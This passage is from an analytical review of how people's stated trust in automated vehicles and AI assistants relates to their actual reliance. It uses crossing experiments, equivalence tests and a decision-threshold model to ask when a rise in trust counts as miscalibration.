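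Low statistical power can also create an apparent gap between ratings and behaviour. If a display improved trust ratings by 0.8 standard deviations and crossing times by 0.4, a study of 20 people would find a significant change in ratings about 92% of the time and in crossing times about 40% of the time. If chance errors in the two measures are unrelated, roughly 55% of such studies would find a significant change in ratings but not in crossing times. Their results would fall in the top right cell even though the display had changed both.

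To show that behaviour stayed the same, researchers need an equivalence test. They first choose the smallest change that would matter, ideally before collecting any data. If they choose 0.3 seconds in either direction, they run one test to rule out a saving of 0.3 seconds or more and another to rule out a delay of that size. If both succeed, any average change is probably too small to matter. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the average change lies entirely between −0.3 and 0.3 seconds.

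The study of 20 people would fail this test even if it found no difference, because its interval would run from about −0.39 to 0.39 seconds. Passing it reliably would take nearly 100 people, assuming the display truly has no effect. A researcher therefore needs a larger study to claim that a display changed nothing than to show that it saved 0.4 seconds.

Wilbrink and Oehl's comparison provides much better evidence of equivalence. For the light band added to augmented reality, the 90% interval for the change in crossing initiation time is roughly −0.15 to 0.19 seconds, so the result would pass an equivalence test with a limit of 0.2 seconds. Maier and colleagues' donation experiment would fail one with a limit of £5, because its data are compatible with a difference of more than £5 between the two kinds of adviser.

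Equivalence tests compare averages, so they can't rule out opposite changes in different people. Tran and colleagues' linked displays may have caused such changes. Researchers could check by having each person cross several times under each condition and seeing whether the same people consistently speed up or slow down.

### When something else decides the action

A display can raise trust without changing behaviour when people would act the same way regardless. When the car in Lyu and colleagues' videos did not yield, people waited until it had passed in 92% of trials. A display was unlikely to make them decide sooner, since crossing earlier would have meant stepping in front of a moving car. When the car did yield, the display raised ratings of clarity and also led people to decide about a second sooner.

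More than 65% of these participants said a text label identifying the car as automated was important to their crossing decisions. But when the car yielded, they took an average of 8.61 seconds to decide with the label and 8.62 seconds without it. People can sincerely overestimate how much a cue affects them when they have already decided based on the car's speed.

Reliance on AI assistants more often depends on effort or the lack of an alternative. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) describes how both can change people's use of automation without changing their trust in it. The students who turned to AI at night, for example, doubted it but had nobody else to ask. Someone with a deadline may accept an answer they would otherwise have checked.

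Users may also ignore an assistant they trust a great deal if they trust their own judgement more. In Patton's warehouse-management experiment, people used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their confidence in doing the task themselves. A citation that raises a user's trust in an assistant may not change their decision if they are already sure of the answer.

Workload affected the use of automation more clearly than trust did in a simulator study of 17 military aviators, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025). The aviators did four tasks at once and could switch on automation for them. Neither their general tendency to trust automation nor their trust in this system significantly predicted how much they used it. They handed over some kinds of task more than others, and they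 followed more of the system's prompts to use automation when their workload was high.

The null result for trust is weak evidence, because a correlation across 17 people has to reach about 0.48 to be significant. The study could easily have missed a moderate link between trust and use. The effects of workload and task type are stronger evidence, since they were large enough to detect even in a sample this small.

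### Evidence that ratings do track behaviour

Other results suggest that ratings and behaviour are related. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), people answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients, with advice from a simulated AI. They gave their own answer, saw the AI's, gave a final answer and learned which was correct. Then they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10, and the researchers compared each rating with the participant's behaviour on the next problem.

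When people disagreed with the AI, they were more likely to switch to its answer if they had just reported high trust. The correlations ranged from 0.80 to 0.95. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

These correlations are less impressive than they look, because Srinivasan and Thomason calculated them across levels of trust. For example, they pooled all the decisions that followed a rating of 7 and found the share in which people switched. Pooling removes most of the variation between individual decisions. If the chance of switching rose evenly from 30% at a trust rating of 0 to 70% at a rating of 10, with equally many decisions at each level, the correlation would be 1 across levels but only about 0.25 across individual decisions.

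Pooling also combines doctors with different levels of knowledge. Those who know more may both trust the AI less and switch less often, without one causing the other. All the doctors had also just learned whether the AI was right, which could affect both their rating and their next decision. The link between trust and reliance among the doctors is still substantial, but raising trust by some other means, such as a citation, might not raise reliance as much.

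The same research shows that reliance can change at a given level of trust. When people doing the science task reported high trust, making them wait ten seconds before their final decision reduced over-reliance. The pause gave them no new information about the AI.

Jayaraman and colleagues found that trust was linked to how people crossed the road. The cars in their study had no external displays but varied in how aggressively they drove, and half of the conditions had traffic signals. In conditions with higher trust, people stepped out when cars were closer and spent more time jaywalking, and in some conditions they looked less at approaching cars while crossing. They also waited longer before crossing, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Trust was unrelated to walking speed.

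The traffic signals could have produced higher trust, longer waits and shorter distances at the same time. People trusted the cars more at crossings with signals, where they could press a button and wait for the cars to get a red light. The cars then stopped one to three metres from the middle of the crossing, so people stepped out close to them. This explanation is simpler than the paper's suggestion that trusting pedestrians were in less of a hurry. The analysis can't easily rule it out because it used the average trust in each of six conditions to predict behaviour.

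Reviews of research on automation find a much weaker link. Patton collected correlations between people's stated trust and their use of, or agreement with, various automated systems. The average was about 0.15, which means differences in trust accounted for only about 2% of the differences in behaviour. Individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. The highest came from an experiment with six people, so the true correlation could be anywhere from slightly negative to nearly perfect.

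Imprecise measurement lowers correlations, but it probably can't explain an average as low as 0.15. If the true correlation were 0.6, random error would have to make up about three-quarters of the variation in each measure to reduce it that far.

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, similarly conclude that more trusting people do not necessarily depend more on automation. They reviewed experiments that varied the automation's reliability. Both trust and use rose with reliability, but trust ratings rose twice as fast. A small study could easily detect the change in ratings and miss the smaller change in behaviour.

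A change in trust can have a large effect on each person's behaviour even when the correlation between trust and behaviour across people is low. People with the same level of trust may rate it differently, and they also differ in skill and caution. A cautious person might wait longer to cross than a bold one at every level of trust, but still cross sooner whenever their own trust rises. To find out whether a display works this way, researchers have to track changes in trust and behaviour within the same person.

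Patton found a somewhat stronger link between trust and watching. People who trusted a system more looked at it less (average correlation −0.31, based on only three correlations). If the same is true of pedestrians, it would strengthen the concern that a reassuring display leads them to watch the car less.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

For each explanation, the next table gives a vehicle case and an assistant case it might fit, and a result that would support it. Some cases could fit more than one explanation.

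| Explanation | Vehicles | AI assistants | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rating measures something else | Clearer message from a car that doesn't yield | Confidence in one's own answer after seeing sources | Direct questions about trust show no rise, or the rise disappears when each person sees only one version |
| The behaviour is poorly measured | Holding a button when one feels safe | Agreeing with answers one already believed | A change appears when people walk, or when researchers record their first answers |
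| The study is too small | Faas and colleagues' field study | *PaperTrail*, with 26 people | A larger study finds a change in behaviour |
| Something else decides the action | A light band added to augmented reality | Students with nobody else to ask | Behaviour starts to follow trust when that other factor changes |

If the last explanation for vehicles is right, and people normally decide when to cross by watching how the vehicle moves, a light should make more difference when that movement is harder to see. The Leeds results fit this prediction, since the light saved more time at night than by day. But the light itself may also have been easier to see in the dark, so a better test would make the braking harder to see while keeping the light equally noticeable.

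The equivalent experiment for assistants would vary how easily users can get help elsewhere. Half of the users could have a tutor or a reliable reference work one click away, while the rest would have only the assistant. If a citation raised trust in both groups but changed reliance only among those with an alternative, lack of choice would be the likely reason for the gap between stated trust and reliance. If the citation changed reliance in neither group, and the experiment was large enough for an equivalence test, that explanation would look much weaker.

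## Whether a rise in stated trust alone counts as miscalibration

Suppose an experiment avoided all these measurement problems and found that a light band made people trust a vehicle more. Suppose also that an equivalence test ruled out any meaningful change in when they crossed, and that the vehicle was as reliable as before. It would still be unclear whether these people now trusted the vehicle too much.

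One view is that a rise in stated trust counts as miscalibration if reliability hasn't risen too. Another is that it doesn't count, because trust can harm people only by changing what they do. A more cautious view is that the extra trust is a risk that hasn't yet shown up in behavior. Some would say that feeling safer is valuable in itself, whether or not pedestrians cross sooner. A small calculation helps in judging all four views.

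### Trust that rises without reaching the threshold

In *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, the sociologist James Coleman compares trusting someone to placing a bet. One of his examples is a London banker who commits £200,000 to a Norwegian shipowner over the phone, with no contract. The bet makes sense if the odds of repayment exceed the possible loss divided by the possible gain.

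The same reasoning applies to a pedestrian deciding whether to cross early, meaning before the car has clearly slowed. People tend to choose between crossing early and waiting until it is clearly safe, according to *Modeling Pedestrian Crossing Behavior* (2024). Let p be the pedestrian's estimate of the chance that the car will yield, B the benefit of crossing early and C the harm of being hit. If waiting counts as zero, crossing early is worthwhile when pB > (1 − p)C, or equivalently when p > C/(B + C).

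If B is 1 and C is 999, the threshold is 0.999. Those values, if anything, understate how much worse it is to be hit than to wait a few seconds. If a signal raises the pedestrian's estimate from 0.90 to 0.98, she trusts the car more and may well say so on a questionnaire, but she still waits because her estimate is below the threshold.

| | Without the signal | With the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Believed chance of yielding | 0.90 | 0.98 |
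| Crosses early? | No | No |
| Error if the car really yields 99% of the time | 0.09 too low | 0.01 too low |
| Error if the car really yields 80% of the time | 0.10 too high | 0.18 too high |

Her ratings and behaviour are the same whether the car yields 99% of the time or 80%, but the signal has removed most of her error in the first case and nearly doubled it in the second. Unchanged behaviour therefore neither shows miscalibration nor rules it out. To tell whether the signal reduced her error or increased it, we need to know how much she trusted the car at the start and how reliable it is.

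A medical test can also change a doctor's belief without changing the decision. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a chapter on interpreting medical tests, describes a patient with typical angina who has a 90% chance of coronary artery disease. An abnormal exercise test raises that to 98%, and a normal one lowers it to 76%. Most doctors would start treatment at any of these probabilities. The 98% figure is still accurate if about 98% of such patients with an abnormal test have the disease.

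Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) surveyed 96 papers on trust calibration in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*. They left out studies that only compared trust with and without an explanation, because nobody can judge whether a rise in trust is appropriate without knowing what the system can do. The same problem applies to the virtual-reality experiment *eHMI for All* (2026), where external displays raised average trust from 2.97 to 3.72. We can't tell from these averages alone whether 2.97 was too low or 3.72 too high.

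### Trust should come from trustworthiness

The best case for counting a rise in stated trust alone as miscalibration comes from Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. They call trust warranted if the system's trustworthiness caused it. If so, making the system better or worse would, in principle, change how much the user trusts it. If it wouldn't, the trust is unwarranted.

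Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who trusts an AI model because it has a polished interface. The user has some reason to do so, since a team with a large budget can afford both a good interface and a good model. But if someone made the model worse and left the interface alone, the user would trust the model just as much. They also cite a study in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly improving their accuracy. Similarly, a citation to a randomly chosen page looks the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

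Warranted trust differs from calibrated trust in Lee and See's sense, which concerns the level of trust and not what produced it. Suppose a car yields 99% of the time and a pedestrian puts the chance at 98% because its lights look expensive. Her trust is almost perfectly calibrated but unwarranted, and it would remain unwarranted even if the car always yielded to her.

So on either account, a rise in trust without a rise in reliability doesn't by itself show miscalibration. The rise can correct earlier undertrust, as in the 99% case. It can also be warranted, depending on what controls the light. If a light band pulses only when the brakes engage, it will stay dark if they fail, and people will trust the car less. If the software turns the band on when it plans to brake, the band could keep pulsing while the brakes fail. A steady status light has no connection to yielding, so any extra trust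 that the car will stop is unwarranted.

This account also gives reason to doubt that some of the ratings measure trust. Jacovi and colleagues hold that trust exists only where the user perceives a risk, and that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness. Someone at home rating a car in a video is in no danger from it. By this standard, their higher rating may not be trust, in which case it can't be miscalibrated trust.

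### Only reliance can cause harm

Some researchers define miscalibration by what people do. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* describes overtrust as "excessive reliance beyond the system's reliability". Coleman treats placing trust as an action with consequences, not merely an expression of confidence. Benk and Sokol (2026) observe in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that even researchers who distinguish trust from reliance often measure both the same way, for example by counting how often people follow an AI's advice.

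None of these works argues that a rise in ratings alone is harmless, but the argument is easy to reconstruct. Mistaken trust matters because of what it leads people to do. A pedestrian who waits at both 0.90 and 0.98 runs the same risk each time. Calling her miscalibrated groups her with someone who walks in front of a moving car, and may distract designers from that person.

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) write that trust ratings don't indicate whether people rely on AI appropriately, and they favour measuring appropriate reliance directly. Their search returned 729 results, but only 22 papers met their criteria, which included an objective measure of appropriate reliance.

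Defining overtrust as overreliance puts the wrong people in the category. Pal and colleagues interviewed a student who turned to AI at night despite calling it terrible at maths. If that student relied on it too much, this would count as overtrust under the definition, even though the student hardly trusted it. The label would also suggest the wrong remedy. The student would learn nothing new from a warning about AI's mistakes, but a tutor who answered questions at night might help.

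Reliance can stay the same and still be inappropriate. As Raees and Papangelis point out, someone who follows every recommendation from a very accurate system will do well even if they can't tell good advice from bad. If a new signal doesn't change that habit, the person is still relying on the system uncritically.

Trust may also affect decisions that crossing experiments don't record, such as whether a parent lets a child walk to school alone or whether a town allows robotaxis. An identical crossing time is therefore good evidence that the display didn't change that crossing, but much weaker evidence that the extra trust has no practical effect anywhere.

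### How extra trust could start to matter

The pedestrian in the calculation waits at both levels of trust, but she has less reason to wait at the higher one. By her own estimate, she would lose an average of 99 units by crossing early at 0.90 and 19 at 0.98. The signal has moved her estimate towards the critical point, whereas Coleman describes people looking for information that moves their estimate well away from it, so that they can be sure of their decision.

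A change of circumstances could then be enough to affect what she does. If she is late, and saving a few seconds is worth 50 to her instead of 1, the threshold drops to about 0.95. She would still wait at 0.90, but she would cross at 0.98. An experiment with people in no hurry would find only a change in ratings, even though the same signal would change her behaviour when she was late.

Experience could have the same effect even if she is not in a hurry. Suppose her estimate carries as much weight as five past encounters. A 2% chance of failure over five encounters is 0.1 expected failures, so after n more encounters in which the car yields, her estimated chance of failure is 0.1/(5 + n), which falls below 0.001 after 96 encounters. If she had started at 0.90, a 10% chance of failure, with the same weight of evidence, it would have taken 496. If she meets two such cars a day, she would first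 cross early after about seven weeks with the signal, compared with about eight months without it.

If the car really yields 99% of the time, there is about a 38% chance that she will see it yield 96 times in a row. Her estimate would be exactly right after five yields but would keep rising, and after 96 it would be just above 0.999, about 0.009 too high. That error is slightly smaller than the error of 0.01 she had when she first saw the signal, and a tenth of the error she had before it. But she now starts crossing early in front of a car that fails to yield one time in a hundred, and she loses an average of 9 units per crossing. A score based only on the size of her error would still rate her as slightly better calibrated than when she first saw the signal.

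The 80% car looks much worse in the table, but she would probably correct that mistake sooner through experience. Within ten encounters, she would have an 89% chance of seeing the car fail to yield at least once, most likely while she was still waiting at the kerb. The mistake is harder to correct when failures are rare, because people can go a long time without seeing one.

People also differ in how close they are to the threshold, so a signal can affect a few of them while barely changing the average. When cars in Lyu and colleagues' videos did not yield, slightly more people crossed in front of cars with a flashing icon than cars without one, even though the icon didn't significantly change the average decision time. The increase could be chance, but it would also be expected if a few people were already close to crossing.

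For AI assistants, there is some direct evidence that trust ratings can predict overreliance. Doctors accepted more wrong diagnoses just after reporting high trust. Srinivasan and Thomason then had the assistant give reasons for its recommendation when people reported low trust and reasons against it when they reported high trust. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38%.

However, much of what the calculation omits would make the pedestrian safer. It treats crossing as a single decision based on one belief, but real pedestrians keep watching the car. *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making* (2024) models their choices using cues such as the time until the car arrives, its speed and how far away it stops. Someone whose general trust has passed 0.999 may still wait if a particular car is coming fast.

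People can also change their minds after stepping out. In *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026), simulated pedestrians abandon some crossings, more often in dense traffic, as earlier studies found with real people. But watching the car doesn't always protect pedestrians. More than a third of the people in the Leeds simulator were on the road when a car with a misleading light drove past.

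Experience also doesn't always make people bolder. In the three-day German experiment, people waited longer at the kerb as they got used to the light band. A latent risk is therefore a prediction that needs testing. If any rise in trust ratings counted as a hidden danger, no evidence could show that a display with higher ratings was safe. Anyone who suspects such a risk should name the conditions expected to reveal it, such as a month of use, time pressure or a faulty light, and test people under them.

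### Comfort may be worth having

In *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction in Shared Spaces* (2025), three participants became anxious when vehicles without displays changed what they were doing. One of them thought a vehicle that was stopping to yield had broken down. Some people waited for every vehicle to pass, while others hurried to get out of the way.

In *Importance of Instruction for Pedestrian–Automated Driving Vehicle Interaction*, people also reported how they felt while crossing. They strongly agreed that they trusted the automated car in 21.3% of trials without a display and 39.4% with one, compared with 60.0% for a car with a human driver. Once people had learned what the display meant, they agreed or strongly agreed that they felt relieved to cross in over 90% of trials, about the same as with the human-driven car. Without a display, they strongly agreed in 24.4%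 of trials, but this figure excludes trials in which they merely agreed, so the difference between the two percentages doesn't measure the display's effect.

These studies measure comfort but don't include an argument for its value. One possible argument is that fear is unpleasant, and pedestrians didn't choose to share the street with driverless cars. If a light makes crossing less frightening without making it more dangerous, people are better off even if they cross when they would have anyway. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* advises doctors to order a test only if the result could change the patient's treatment. By that rule, a light that never changed anyone's crossing would not be worth fitting. But a patient might reasonably want the test for peace of mind, and a pedestrian might want the light for the same reason.

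The argument is stronger for people who take a long detour or stay at home because they are afraid to cross. Crossing experiments miss them almost entirely, because every participant has agreed to stand at a kerb, real or simulated. If a display persuaded such people to go out, it would change their behaviour in a way that crossing times wouldn't show.

However, comfort is worth much less when it rests on a mistake. If the car yields only 80% of the time, a pedestrian who felt reassured would probably rather have known that. Her anxiety may also have been useful if it kept her watching the traffic. Even if the comfort is worth having, she may still be miscalibrated, because a display can make people happier and also lead them to trust a car too much.

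Designers may be able to give people the same comfort as a display does, with a better reason for it, by making the car brake gently. In the Spanish field study by Izquierdo and colleagues, people were about as confident that the car would yield when it braked gently without a display as when it braked abruptly with one. Gentle braking also started further away, which gave them more time to see that the car was stopping.

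### A light band and a charitable donation

In the clearest vehicle case, Wilbrink and Oehl added a light band to an augmented-reality display. The band made people feel safer but barely changed their crossing times.

The band pulsed only when the vehicle was braking, so there is little reason to call the extra reassurance unwarranted. It is impossible to say whether people felt safer than they should have, because nobody asked them how likely they thought the vehicle was to stop. Anyone who cares only about reliance would see no problem. The latent risk remains an open question, which a study could test by letting people get used to both displays and then making the band pulse on a vehicle that kept going. The gain in comfort was real but modest, since people already felt fairly safe.

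The closest match among the assistant experiments is the one in which people trusted ChatGPT much more than human advisers but gave similar amounts to charity. Calibration is hard even to define here, because there is no correct amount to give.

Benk and Sokol think this problem is common. Calibration assumes that someone can tell whether the AI's output is correct and that the user's goals stay fixed. Those assumptions hold for what they call small-world problems, where the options and possible outcomes are known. They contrast these with the case of a hiker who asks an AI which path to take as a storm approaches. The AI correctly recommends the shorter path, but the path has no shelter, and the hiker slips in the rain and is hurt. The hiker was right to trust the AI about distance, but shelter mattered too. In the donation experiment, the conversation might also have changed what people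 wanted to do with their money, which would change the standard for judging the advice.

Jacovi and colleagues argue that trust is always trust in a system to do some particular thing, which they call a contract. Researchers could still check whether people's trust in ChatGPT's facts about the charity matched the accuracy of those facts, but they could not check in the same way whether people were right to trust its advice on how much to give.

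The similar donations are somewhat reassuring if reliance is the only concern, although the experiment could have missed a modest difference. The latent risk is more worrying, because ChatGPT mostly supported what people already planned, so the experiment didn't test how far they would follow its advice. This also makes the value of comfort harder to judge, since people may have enjoyed talking to an adviser they trusted, but some of that enjoyment may have come from hearing that they were right.

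### What an evaluator would need to measure

What to measure depends on which of the four answers an evaluator wants to test.

| Concern | What to measure | Result that would show a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Trust doesn't come from trustworthiness | Trust before and after adding the signal, the system's real reliability, and trust again after changing that reliability | Trust moves away from the real figure, or stays the same when reliability changes |
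| Reliance causes harm | What people do when the signal or advice is right, when it is wrong and when there is none | People act on wrong signals or advice more often |
| Risk appears later | The same people over several weeks, including when they are hurried or distracted, with a failure trial at the end | People start taking risks they avoided at first |
| Comfort has its own value | Anxiety, detours and trips not made, and whether people still want the signal once they know how reliable the system is | Anxiety doesn't fall, or people no longer want the signal |

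For the first row, researchers could replace the usual rating scale with a question such as "Out of 1,000 cars like this one, how many would stop for you?" The answer is in the same units as the car's record. People may struggle to distinguish 980 from 999, but the question would at least identify someone who expects 980 cars to stop when only 800 would.

Wischnewski and colleagues found that researchers most often test calibration by comparing trust in a more reliable system with trust in a less reliable one. This shows whether people can tell the systems apart, but they may still trust both too much. Jacovi and colleagues propose measuring trust, changing the system's real trustworthiness and measuring trust again. If trust falls after the system gets worse, this shows that people noticed, but here too the remaining trust could still be too high.

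Behaviour can't replace these questions about trust. Srinivasan and Thomason tried several ways of estimating users' trust from records of their interactions with an assistant, but none accurately predicted when trust was low or high.

Establishing the system's real reliability may take the most work. To show with 95% confidence that a car fails to yield in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters, researchers would need about 3,000 encounters without a failure. No crossing experiment comes close to that number, but a robotaxi company could collect the data on ordinary streets. Researchers would also need to study pedestrians' trust there, and Wischnewski and colleagues found no field studies among the papers they surveyed.
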